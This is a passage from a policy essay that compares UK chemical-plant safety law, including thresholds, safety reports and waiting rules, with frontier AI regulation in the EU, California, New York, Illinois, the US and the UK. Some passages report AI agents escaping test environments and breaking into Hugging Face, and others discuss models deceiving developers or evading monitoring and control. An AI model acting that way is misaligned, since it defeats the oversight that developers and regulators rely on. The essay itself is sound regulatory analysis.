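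The American rule also requires the analysis team to have expertise in engineering and operations, and to include someone with experience of that particular process and someone who knows the analysis method. The employer keeps the finished analysis and does not have to send it to the regulator or wait for a reply before starting up, though an inspector may ask to see it later. The rule gives officials more control than COMAH does over how a company does its study, but less over when it opens the plant.

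New South Wales comes closest to making HAZOP itself compulsory. When the planning authorities there approve a hazardous development, they can require a HAZOP as a condition. The study must usually be done before construction and led by an independent person whom the planning department has approved. Because the condition applies only to the owner of that plant, officials can limit the requirement to plants where the detailed design matters.

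Britain had used planning permission in a similar way before CIMAH. At Mossmorran in Scotland, hazard surveys were a condition of planning permission for new installations. According to Barrell, a firm of international consultants carried out the surveys and HSE oversaw the work. Planning authorities can impose such a condition on the next application without waiting for a national scheme, but it does not cover plants that already have permission.

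### Twenty-five years

| Year | Step | Years after Flixborough |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 | The ACMH makes its first recommendations | 2 |
| 1978 | The Health and Safety Commission publishes draft rules on notification and surveys | 4 |
| 1982 | Ministers make the notification rules | 8 |
| 1984 | CIMAH introduces the safety report | 10 |
| 1989 | Existing sites have to send their reports | About 15 |
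| 1999 | New sites have to wait for the regulator's conclusions | About 25 |

The UK did more before it required safety reports than the table shows. The general duties of the 1974 Act applied almost from the start, planning authorities were consulting HSE in significant numbers from 1976, and the Canvey studies led companies to reduce risks before the law required safety reports. HSE also used the time to find the sites, recruit specialists and learn from the first surveys. If ministers had demanded reports in 1976, HSE would have received hundreds of documents that it had no staff or agreed methods to judge.

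That explains the early years better than the later ones. By 1992 the Commission had published its proposal for a new directive, and Williams expected the member states to adopt it early in 1993 and implement it within 18 months. They adopted it at the end of 1996, and the British regulations followed in 1999. The duty to wait came more than four years later than he had expected, by which time HSE had been reading safety reports for over a decade.

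CIMAH's duties also took effect in an odd order at existing sites. In Barrell's timetable, operators had to finish their own emergency plans by April 1985 and local authorities theirs by October, and neighbours had to receive information by January 1986. The safety report was due three years after that. Operators and local authorities therefore had to plan for accidents before anyone had to send HSE a full account of which accidents could happen, although it made sense to begin with the measures that could save lives soonest. A plant that opened in 1975 could have operated for about 14 years before its owner had to submit a safety report.

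## Which plants and which models are covered

The duty to write a safety report has never applied to every chemical plant. Officials decided which plants were dangerous enough to include mainly by the weight of hazardous substances on site.

### Ten tonnes of chlorine

The Advisory Committee on Major Hazards worked from a list of named chemicals. As Williams explains, each had a quantity above which the committee thought an accident could seriously affect people outside the site. The 1982 notification rules followed the same approach. For most substances, the 2015 regulations set a lower quantity at which they start to apply and a higher one at which the operator has to write a safety report.

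| Substance | Notify HSE (1982) | Regulations apply (2015) | Safety report due (2015) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chlorine | 10 tonnes | 10 tonnes | 25 tonnes |
| Liquefied petroleum gas, stored under pressure | 25 tonnes | 50 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Anhydrous ammonia | 100 tonnes | 50 tonnes | 200 tonnes |

For chlorine, the hazard survey that HSE never introduced would have started at 100 tonnes, so the present duty is much stricter.

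Weight is a poor measure of risk because it doesn't reflect how well the operator maintains the tank or how many people live next to it. But it limits how much can escape, and both the operator and an inspector can work it out before anything goes wrong. The thresholds also allow for differences between chemicals. An operator must now submit a safety report for 150 kg of methyl isocyanate, the gas that killed thousands of people at Bhopal in India in December 1984, so a kilogram of it counts for as much as 167 kg of chlorine.

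Temperature can matter as much as the substance. The 2015 regulations apply to a site that holds at least 5,000 tonnes of a flammable liquid such as ethanol at room temperature. If the operator keeps the liquid above its normal boiling point, as Nypro did with its cyclohexane, the threshold falls to 10 tonnes, because much of the liquid would turn to vapour as it escaped.

An operator cannot avoid the rules by holding a little of everything. For substances with the same type of hazard, the regulations apply if

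q₁/Q₁ + q₂/Q₂ + … ≥ 1,

where q is the quantity of each substance on the site and Q is its threshold. A site with 6 tonnes of chlorine and 25 tonnes of ammonia is below both of the lower thresholds, but 6/10 + 25/50 = 1.1, so it is covered. Similarly, three tanks of 9 tonnes of chlorine count as 27 tonnes, and the operator has to write a report.

### The sites just below the line

About 1,250 sites faced the new report duty in 1984, but only about 250 of them had the largest inventories. About four in five reports would therefore have come from sites with smaller stocks, which helps explain why Barrell doubted that those reports were worth the effort. Some of the 1,250 may not have been among the 1,750 notified sites, since CIMAH also covered premises that the notification rules had missed.

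Barrell also questioned the thresholds, and suggested everyone would accept that 24 and 26 tonnes of butane, stored in the same way on the same site, differ little in hazard or risk. With the threshold at 25 tonnes, only the operator with 26 tonnes had to notify HSE. Any cut-off has this problem, and Barrell's answer was to concentrate on the priority sites and then apply the lessons to the design and operation of what HSE called "sub-notifiables".

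The threshold decided only which operators had to report to HSE. All operators, including the one with 24 tonnes, still had general duties under the 1974 Act to run a safe plant, which makes an arbitrary threshold much easier to defend.

Williams writes that the negotiators of the 1982 European directive also limited its scope to avoid overstretching resources, and warns that a site the directive did not cover could still have a major accident with effects beyond its boundary. British officials wanted the thresholds to produce an "equivalence of harm" wherever possible, so that the threshold quantity of one substance could do about as much damage as the threshold quantity of another.

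### How Europe repaired the lists

Europe revised some of the quantities in 1987 because of Bhopal. A further amendment in 1988 followed a fire in November 1986 at a Sandoz warehouse in Switzerland, where firefighting water washed pesticides into the Rhine. The directive had treated storage more leniently than processing, a distinction Barrell had questioned two years before the fire. The 1988 amendment brought in many more storage sites, and the proposal for a new directive removed the distinction.

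That proposal also reduced the need to add each new chemical to a list by name. It cut the named substances from 178 to about 37 and relied more on categories such as "toxic" and "highly flammable". A new substance would come under the rules as soon as it was classified under the existing law on labelling dangerous goods.

A category works only if people agree on how to test what belongs in it. The proposal added a category for substances that endanger the environment, but at first the category included only those that harm aquatic life, because nobody had yet agreed a standard for the others.

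### Compute and revenue

Most frontier AI laws use training compute to define which models they cover, as the rules for plants use tonnes. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, and models trained with more of it have generally been more capable. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists California, New York and Illinois as the three American states with such laws. According to Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026), California's SB 53 inspired the other two.

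| Law | Compute threshold | Other tests |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations | The Commission can designate a model below the threshold, for example because of its abilities or number of users |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | The heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | More than 10²⁶ operations | Developer's annual revenue above $500 million |

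Under the EU AI Act, a model that crosses the threshold is presumed to pose systemic risks, but its developer can argue that it does not. California's threshold is a fixed definition, like the 25-tonne threshold for butane.

The laws count more compute than the first training run uses. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that California's total includes any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The recitals of the EU Act also mention compute used to generate synthetic training data. This could matter for a small model trained on a much larger one's answers, a case that California's definition does not mention.

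A California Assembly committee added the revenue test to SB 53 to avoid overburdening smaller startups, and the test is unrelated to hazard. The threshold was initially $100 million, and legislators later raised it to $500 million. British chemical law has no revenue test, so a small family firm with 30 tonnes of chlorine has to write a safety report, just as ICI did.

### The 10²⁶ problem

Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed on 4 December that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). California counts operations used in reinforcement learning, and Anthropic's Sam McCandlish has clarified that the company's figure includes them, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN (2026)), a post on the forum LessWrong.

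Most of these models appear not to be "frontier models" under California's law, but Anthropic may still be a "frontier developer". The definition in the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* covers anyone who has trained a frontier model or started to train one. A single model above the threshold is enough, and a commenter on the LessWrong post thinks Anthropic's largest models probably exceed it. The main duties to publish safety information concern a developer's frontier models, so a company can be a frontier developer while most of the models it releases fall outside those duties.

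The chemical regulations avoid this by covering the site. A site with three 9-tonne tanks of chlorine is covered because the quantities are added together. California's law does not add together the computation used to train separate models, so three models trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations each are not covered. This makes some sense, because three medium-sized models do not combine into a large one as three leaks might. But the total would be a reasonable guide to whether a developer is working at the frontier.

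Updates may bring some models back into coverage. Suppose a developer spends 8 × 10²⁵ operations on a model and another 10²⁵ on each new version, with every version built on the last. The third new version crosses the threshold with a total of 1.1 × 10²⁶, though it may be only slightly more capable than the second. How many Claude models this affects depends on whether Anthropic's totals include the earlier versions. McCandlish's clarification, as backslashN reports it, does not settle this.

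The practical effect is probably small for now, because Anthropic publishes risk reports under its own policy anyway. But a legal duty exists so that the public does not have to rely on a company's policy.

The more serious difficulty is that developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of compute, whereas ten tonnes of chlorine could poison as many people today as in 1982. The LessWrong commenter guesses that the training methods introduced in 2026 cut the compute needed for a given capability to about a third. If so, a developer could now match a model that took 3 × 10²⁶ operations with one that takes 10²⁶, and the new model would fall just outside California's definition while being as dangerous as the old one.

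This also changes the effect of avoiding the threshold. A chemical company that cuts its stock of chlorine from 30 tonnes to 9 escapes most of the paperwork, but its neighbours are safer because, as Kletz liked to say, what you don't have can't leak. A developer that gets under 10²⁶ operations with a better algorithm has made it possible to produce the same hazard with less compute.

California's law includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

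One response is to lower the threshold. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected on 30 November to a proposed cutoff of 10²⁵ FLOPs. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports the argument that this is about 100 times below the leading models, at roughly 10²⁷, and would burden smaller developers. Four days later, Kaplan's disclosure weakened the claim about the size of the gap, which is less than tenfold for most of the year's Claude models. The concern about smaller developers still stands, because as training gets cheaper, a fixed threshold of 10²⁵ would cover more and more small companies, some with models well behind the frontier.

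Compute is also harder to check than the contents of a tank. Kaplan wrote that public estimates of Anthropic's training compute had typically been too high. The LessWrong commenter, who follows these figures closely, had estimated the Opus 4 models at about 3 × 10²⁶ and now thinks several of them were below 10²⁶. An official without access to the company's records could easily misjudge whether a model is above the threshold.

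### Capability, size and use

An alternative is to measure what the model can do. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of a model's error in predicting text after the first stage of its training. Developers would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Pachocki intended the limits to pace development, but a law could also use pretraining loss to decide which models to cover.

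Kaplan's main objection is that loss, measured in the first stage of training, misses everything a model later learns through reinforcement learning. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that GPT-4o and o1, two older OpenAI models, have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of general capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 against 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Kaplan adds that a developer could easily make its loss look worse without weakening the model, and that limiting only the first stage would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may carry a greater risk of misaligned behaviour. The alternative is to track loss together with the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

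Capability is also hard to measure. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, points out that no existing scale has units of constant size, as degrees Celsius do, so nobody can say exactly how much better one model is than another. This matters less for a legal threshold, which only has to put models on the correct side of a line. It would be more worrying if an overall score hid a specific danger, since a model with a mediocre overall score might be very good at designing toxins.

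The chemical categories treat each kind of harm separately, so a substance can qualify as toxic without being flammable. An AI law could do the same for biology, hacking and so on, but it would need standard tests like those chemists already had for toxicity. It could begin with the abilities that are easiest to test, as the European proposal began with harm to life in water.

Compute is still useful as an early trigger because a developer can measure capability only once it has a model to test, and some hazards arise during training. A law could use a fairly low compute threshold to decide who has to do a first hazard study and notify the authorities, then use test results to decide which models need a full report. This would resemble the two levels of the chemical regulations, except that a model could move up a level without any change in its training compute.

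Covering the developer would avoid arguments about individual models, but revenue is a poor test of which developers to cover. A startup that had raised $2 billion but had almost no sales could train a model using well over 10²⁶ operations and still avoid California's heaviest duties. The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot measure published by the California Attorney General, lists other signs of size, including more than $1 billion raised for AI development, more than $500 million a year spent on AI research and development, and more than 500 AI staff. It also has a separate capability requirement, so size alone would not be enough.

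Regulating by use works well where the use is known, as with the water utility's agent. The EU Act has separate rules for high-risk uses such as choosing job applicants. But a general-purpose model has no single use, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in a test. A law that covered only products in public use could repeat Europe's mistake of regulating dangerous material more leniently when it was stored in warehouses than when it was being processed.

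Whatever measure a law uses will need revising. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have let a state agency reset the compute thresholds, according to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*. Under SB 53, the Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the Legislature. Its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, and annually after that, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. In November 2026, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* announced a broader recommendation that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies. These standards could serve the same purpose as the general duties of the 1974 Act.

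## What AI law requires before release

No law on frontier AI in the European Union, the United States or the UK makes developers wait for an official reply before releasing a model. Several laws require them to publish or send something by the day of release. The European Commission and the US government have also found ways to stop a model they think is dangerous.

British chemical law puts these elements in a fixed order. The operator looks for hazards systematically, writes its case, sends it to the authority and waits for the answer. The operator revises the case when the site changes, and the authority can prohibit operation. The table applies the same tests to AI rules and gives the date each set took or takes effect.

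| Regime | Systematic search for hazards? | Written demonstration? | Authority gets it before release? | Release waits for a reply? | Revised after changes? | Power to stop release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMAH, for chemical sites (2015) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EU AI Act and code of practice (August 2025) | Yes, for companies that sign the code | Yes | By release, or up to 15 working days after | No | Yes | Yes, since August 2026 |
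| California, SB 53 (January 2026) | No | Only summaries of the company's own assessments | Company publishes them by release | No | Yes, if the change is substantial | No specific power |
| New York, RAISE Act (January 2027) | No | As in California | As in California | No | As in California | Fines only |
| Illinois, SB 315 (January 2027, main duties 2028) | No | As in California, with a yearly audit | As in California | No | As in California | Fines only |
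| US federal practice (June 2026) | No | No | Voluntary, up to 30 days before | Not by law | No | Export controls |
| UK | No | No | Voluntary testing | No | No | No specific power |

### The European Union

EU law comes closest to the chemical regulations. Under the AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the compute threshold, or of learning that it will. Article 55 then requires the developer to evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act does not specify how to meet these duties. A voluntary code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, gives more detail. Developers can follow it to show that they comply with the Act.

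Companies that sign the code agree to list possible risks from types given in an appendix, consider which model features could produce each one, and work out scenarios in which the harm would happen. Whatever else they identify, they must also assess four risks: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. OpenAI's governance framework covers exactly those four, so companies may easily treat the compulsory minimum as the whole list.

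Before release, the company writes a model report describing the risks, tests and safeguards and explaining why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. The Commission's AI Office must have the report by the time the model goes on the market. But a company acting in good faith may send a shorter interim version and deliver the full report up to 15 working days later, so the AI Office could receive it three weeks after the public started using the model. Even the 1984 CIMAH regulations required a new site to send HSE its report three months before the plant could start.

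A company that does not sign the code can show in another way that it meets the Act's requirements, as Meta chose to do in 2025. Meta's position is like that of a refinery owner who prefers not to use HAZOP.

The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models*. The Commission can therefore act on a weak model report, though usually when people are already using the model.

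The Commission may first use these powers in a case about testing. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after both disclosed that AI agents had got out of test environments. According to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026), some lawyers think the Act does not cover such cases because it exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. The Commission has a reasonable answer, since Article 55 expressly includes systemic risks that stem from a model's development. If the lawyers are right, Europe's most detailed safety rules would not apply to the stage at which the summer's worst incidents happened.

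### California, New York and Illinois

California's earlier, stricter bill, SB 1047, would have prohibited the release of a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but it was vetoed. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes its successor, SB 53, as the first frontier AI safety law in the United States. Analysts at the California Assembly called SB 53 "a very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency.

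*California SB 53* (2025), as reproduced in AGORA, requires a large developer to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain how the company sets capability thresholds, reviews its safeguards before deployment, uses outside assessors and manages risks from using its models internally. It does not have to explain how the company identified the hazards behind the thresholds, so a company could comply fully even if it had compiled its list of threats hastily.

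The developer must also publish a transparency report "before, or concurrently with" deploying a new model. Most of it is basic information, such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and disclose how far outside evaluators took part. It can publish all this at launch, so nobody outside the company has to see it earlier.

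"Deploy" means giving a model to a third party, other than mainly for development or evaluation. A company can therefore use a model internally for months before the report is due. During that time, its only regular duty to the state is to send the Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. These summaries are useful, and Britain's factory inspectors had nothing like them before Flixborough, but a developer that has not assessed this risk has nothing to summarise.

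SB 53 makes voluntary promises legally binding, which is a large part of what happened to ICI's hazard studies. If a company's framework includes a HAZOP of every test environment, the company must carry them out. But a company with a vague framework takes on fewer obligations, and any company can change its framework. It has 30 days after a material change to publish the new version and its reasons, so it could weaken a commitment, release a model under the weaker version and publish the change afterwards.

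The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Flixborough killed 28 people, so it would have met the casualty threshold only if at least 23 others were seriously injured.

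The definition of a reportable incident is also narrow. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt in the July break-in at Hugging Face. A model that deceives its developer to get round monitoring can count too, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to elicit it. Lawyers could argue either way about whether agents that escaped from a hacking test meet that last condition.

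New York passed its own law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025 and then rewrote it to resemble California's. Governor Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and they take effect on 1 January 2027, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. The wording in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) is a little tougher than California's. A developer's framework must describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each subject, while a Californian framework describes how the company "approaches" it. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical incident, compared with 15 days in California. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

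New York bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts but includes nothing about hazards, and the penalty for not having one is $1,000 a day. This requirement is much closer to Britain's 1982 notification rules than to a safety report.

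New York's requirements could expand. A new office in the state's financial services department will run the scheme at developers' expense, and it can make rules that require further reporting, including requiring developers to submit their safety frameworks. The 1974 Act similarly let British ministers add duties later, but New York's power covers reporting and publication and probably would not allow the office to make a developer delay a release.

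Illinois will require independent audits of frontier developers. The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, is the first law in the country to do so, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to have a framework and an audit begin a year later. Each large developer must then hire an auditor every year with expertise in frontier model safety and no financial conflict of interest. The auditor can see unredacted documents, according to Wilson Sonsini. A summary and a redacted report go to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, and to the public.

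The audit checks whether the company has complied with the law's requirements for its framework. An auditor could confirm that a developer ran every test it promised without asking whether its list of threats was complete. An official can similarly confirm that every HAZOP action has an owner without asking whether the study missed a hazard. The audit is also annual, so a model released just after one audit might not be covered by another for a year. An earlier draft of California's SB 53 also included annual audits, but delayed them until 2030 so that a new audit industry could grow, the California Assembly noted. The final law left them out.

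Developers will probably treat the three laws as one. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them a de facto national standard because no major developer is likely to offer a separate model outside those states. OpenAI supports this and calls it "reverse federalism", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Pritzker saw it as a substitute for the federal law that Congress and the president had been unwilling to pass, according to remarks quoted in Dougherty's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026).

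### Washington

The US has no federal statute on frontier AI. An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release, and it expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement. On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally govern what may leave the country, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The models were available again on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request.

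Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the administration's system is licensing in practice. The system lacks most of what makes permissioning bearable for a chemical company. The owner of a new chlorine works can look up what the safety report must contain and on what grounds HSE may prohibit operation. In early November, however, the administration was still refusing to release information about its testing framework, according to The Information. Developers need that information to prepare good evidence.

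A discussion draft of the "Great American AI Act", by two members of Congress from different parties, would have the government license and oversee independent verification organisations that large developers would hire as auditors (DLA Piper, 2026). Virginia has ordered a study of whether the same idea would work there.

Anthropic has circulated its own bill. According to The Brussels Times' *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law* (2026), which draws on a Politico report, the bill would let the government block a launch over the risk of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. These grounds are close to California's definition of catastrophic risk. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, argued for regulation that week, complaining that his children's toys were more tightly regulated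 than the AI he worked on.

Safety advocates considered Anthropic's leaked draft AI safety bill weaker than the main bill already before Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the main complaints were that evaluators would need no licence, that the government would have to convince a court that a catastrophic risk was imminent, and that the bill would override some state laws. Anthropic responded to the complaint about state laws by calling the wording "not precise enough" and promising to rewrite it.

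The requirement to go to court matters more for a pre-release duty. Under COMAH the authority also needs grounds to prohibit operation, but the plant stays shut while the authority looks for them. Under Anthropic's draft as reported, the government would have to prove, perhaps within days, that a model the company knows far better threatens imminent catastrophe. Going to court is a sensible protection against an arbitrary ban like the one Anthropic had arguably just experienced, and the government could argue its case better if the developer had to hand over its hazard analysis some weeks earlier.

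### The United Kingdom

In July 2025 a British minister answered a question about compulsory testing before release by promising AI legislation (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Asked a similar question that October, the government replied that the AI Security Institute already tested models before and after deployment, by voluntary agreement with developers, and had tested more than 30 (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025, a separate page on testing). By April 2026 Narayan was telling MPs that the UK believed "the vast majority of AI systems should be regulated at the point of use" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

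Regulating AI by its use means, for example, that a medical regulator deals with AI in hospitals and a financial regulator with AI in banks. This does little about hazards that exist before anyone has chosen a use. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* points out that many of these regulators also lack the money, powers and technical knowledge for the job.

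Parliament became much less patient after the summer's incidents. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan to ask whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Eleven days later Stan reported that more than 70 MPs and peers had asked Andy Burnham's government to support a ban on superintelligence, and that the government had replied that this was not the right approach (*70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, 2026). Narayan (2026) then wrote to Liam Byrne, chair of the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, that ministers were keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", which leaves a waiting rule possible without committing anyone to it.

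Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee invited the companies to give evidence. It published questions in advance in *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026). One was whether developers should decide for themselves if a model is powerful enough to need independent testing, or whether the law should require such testing. On 13 October the committee heard from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety, then put their evidence to current staff of four developers.

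*Guardrails for growth* followed on 18 November. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee praised the AI Security Institute but stressed that it is not a regulator. Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the institute will see a model before release, that it will hear about an incident, or that anything will happen if the institute and the company disagree about whether a model is safe. The last gap is the most serious because it arises even when everyone cooperates.

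The committee listed ten gaps in UK law on frontier AI, most of them in areas that an HSE inspector's work at a large chemical site already covers. The inspector can enter the site, receives the operator's evidence before start-up, hears about accidents and can prohibit operation. The committee found that UK law has no equivalent of these for frontier AI. It also wanted ministers to define which harms and levels of risk are acceptable, and said that a government accountable to Parliament must make these decisions, rather than developers.

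Alongside rules for known risks, the committee suggested a statutory duty on AI developers to prevent harm. Like the general duties of the 1974 Act, this would cover hazards that nobody had thought to put in a regulation. But officials might still not know about a hazard the duty covers, as happened at Flixborough. Nypro was under some kind of general duty of care throughout the two months it used the bypass, and no official knew the bypass was there. A duty to supply evidence before release would let somebody check whether a developer had done enough to prevent harm. The committee saw the approaches as interlocking and thought none sufficient alone.

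The Joint Committee on Human Rights reached a related view in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), which was mainly concerned with discrimination, privacy and redress. It found that large developers have too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that deploy their systems, even though those organisations often have less money and are less able to spot a danger. It concluded that responsibility should lie with those best able to prevent the harm. The developer is normally best able to prevent harm caused by a flaw in the model itself.

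The government normally has two months to answer a select committee, so a reply to *Guardrails for growth* is due in January 2027.

### Reasons to make release wait

Under most of the laws above, officials may not learn about a danger until a model is released or later, which may be too late. If a model can guide an amateur through making a pathogen and the company withdraws it after ten days, the people who used it in those ten days keep what they learned. A developer can also change a lot before release, such as who gets access and what the filters block, without breaking anything customers have built.

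An operator under COMAH must wait for the regulator's response before starting operations, which also gives it a strong reason to answer the regulator's questions quickly and fully. A developer under California's law can release its model without waiting, and it loses little by answering slowly once the model is on sale.

The committee's main argument is economic. It cites estimates that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to UK labour productivity growth, worth up to £38 billion a year in extra output, and argues that people will not adopt AI they do not trust. In a Lords debate on 4 June 2026, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2026), one speaker said that regulation is not the enemy of growth, and asked ministers whether they would regulate AI's development as well as its use and require testing before deployment.

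This argument is plausible but hard to test. The productivity figures are estimates of what AI might do for the economy, and nobody has shown how much of the gain depends on a pre-release rule. People are willing to fly because officials certify aircraft, but hundreds of millions already use uncertified chatbots. Trust probably matters more to a hospital or bank choosing a system than to someone asking for a recipe.

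### Delay and cost

A company that finishes a new model every two months and has to wait 30 days before releasing each one will still release six models a year, each 30 days later than it otherwise would. If every company has to wait, the industry's output falls very little. But a company whose rivals are exempt loses a month's lead with each release, which is a long time in a competitive market.

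The delay also affects people the model would help. If a new model can find security flaws that criminals are already using, a month's delay leaves those flaws open for another month. The regulator could reduce this harm by allowing limited access during the examination, for example to the teams who maintain the software. It could also start the examination early, because much of the hazard analysis concerns the company's test environments, accounts and monitoring, which exist before the model does. The operator of a chemical site similarly sends a first report before construction.

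A waiting rule for AI would need a deadline. COMAH allows the authority a "reasonable period", which is acceptable to the owner of a plant that takes three years to build. An AI developer could reasonably ask for a fixed number of days, after which it may release the model unless the authority objects. But that would repeat the 1984 rule, which let a company start if HSE had not replied. A better compromise might be to let the authority extend the period once, with written reasons, so that it has more time for difficult models without delaying routine ones.

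Smaller firms worry about paperwork that OpenAI can assign to a department of fifty people. One answer is the revenue tests in California and New York, which spare smaller firms some duties. The analysis itself may also cost less than people fear, if ICI's phenol study is any guide.

A rule for developers can also save small companies money, because most of them build on somebody else's model. Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, argues that a single regulator for the underlying models could reduce the total burden, compared with leaving everything to the regulators of each use. If a hundred firms build products on one model, it is wasteful for each to test whether prompts can make it reveal customers' data, and few of them could do so properly. The rule would impose real costs on startups that train very capable models themselves, but those models might be hazardous.

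Ritchie's proposal is modest in another way, since the law would only enforce what companies have already agreed to do: test models before deployment and tell governments how they did it.

### Standards that may be wrong

*AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), notes that experts still disagree about what the risks of AI are, how likely they are and how to reduce them. If a legislature writes today's tests into law, companies may in two years be running tests that no longer detect anything. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, calls this an evidence dilemma, because acting early may entrench bad policies and acting late may leave people exposed to serious harm. AEI concludes that compulsory transparency is the right place to start, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

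The objection is strong against a law that prescribes particular tests, but much less so against one that requires a systematic search for hazards and leaves the method to the developer, as British chemical law does. In the late 1970s, when there was no agreement on what level of risk was tolerable, HSE accepted several kinds of hazard survey and learned from them what to ask for. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence in much the same way. Requiring developers to submit the full analysis some weeks before release would produce better evidence than summaries on a website, even if the authority initially had no power to object.

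But if a company must wait for a reply, somebody has to decide what a good enough analysis looks like. Without an agreed standard, the authority's answers will depend on who reads the report, and two similar models could get different treatment. This is a good reason to phase the duty in. The UK required the report in 1984 and made companies wait for a reply in 1999. Fifteen years would be far too long for AI, but the order made sense. For the first year or two, developers could submit their analyses in advance without having to wait, while the authority published what it found lacking.

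### Developers and models out of reach

Most of the leading developers are American or Chinese, and the committee accepts that they are outside the UK's jurisdiction. A chemical plant is subject to the law of the country it stands in, but a developer in San Francisco can serve customers in Leeds without owning a building in Britain.

Governments usually reach developers based elsewhere by regulating access to their market. The EU's rules apply to any company that places a model on the European market, wherever the model was trained, and New York's apply to models that operate even partly in the state. The UK could do the same, but its market is smaller. A developer might respond by launching in Britain a few months late or not at all, and British companies would then fall behind competitors in countries without the rule. Developers can threaten this more credibly against the UK alone than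 against the EU or California.

Chemical companies faced a version of this problem in the 1970s. Safety reports cost money, and a duty that applied only in Britain would have put British plants at a disadvantage to Dutch and German ones. The Seveso Directive eased the problem by placing the same minimum duty on plants in every member state. Its preamble cited the risk of unequal competition between countries as one reason for common rules. The directive also required ICI's competitors to spend money on safety, which Kletz had hoped to achieve through persuasion.

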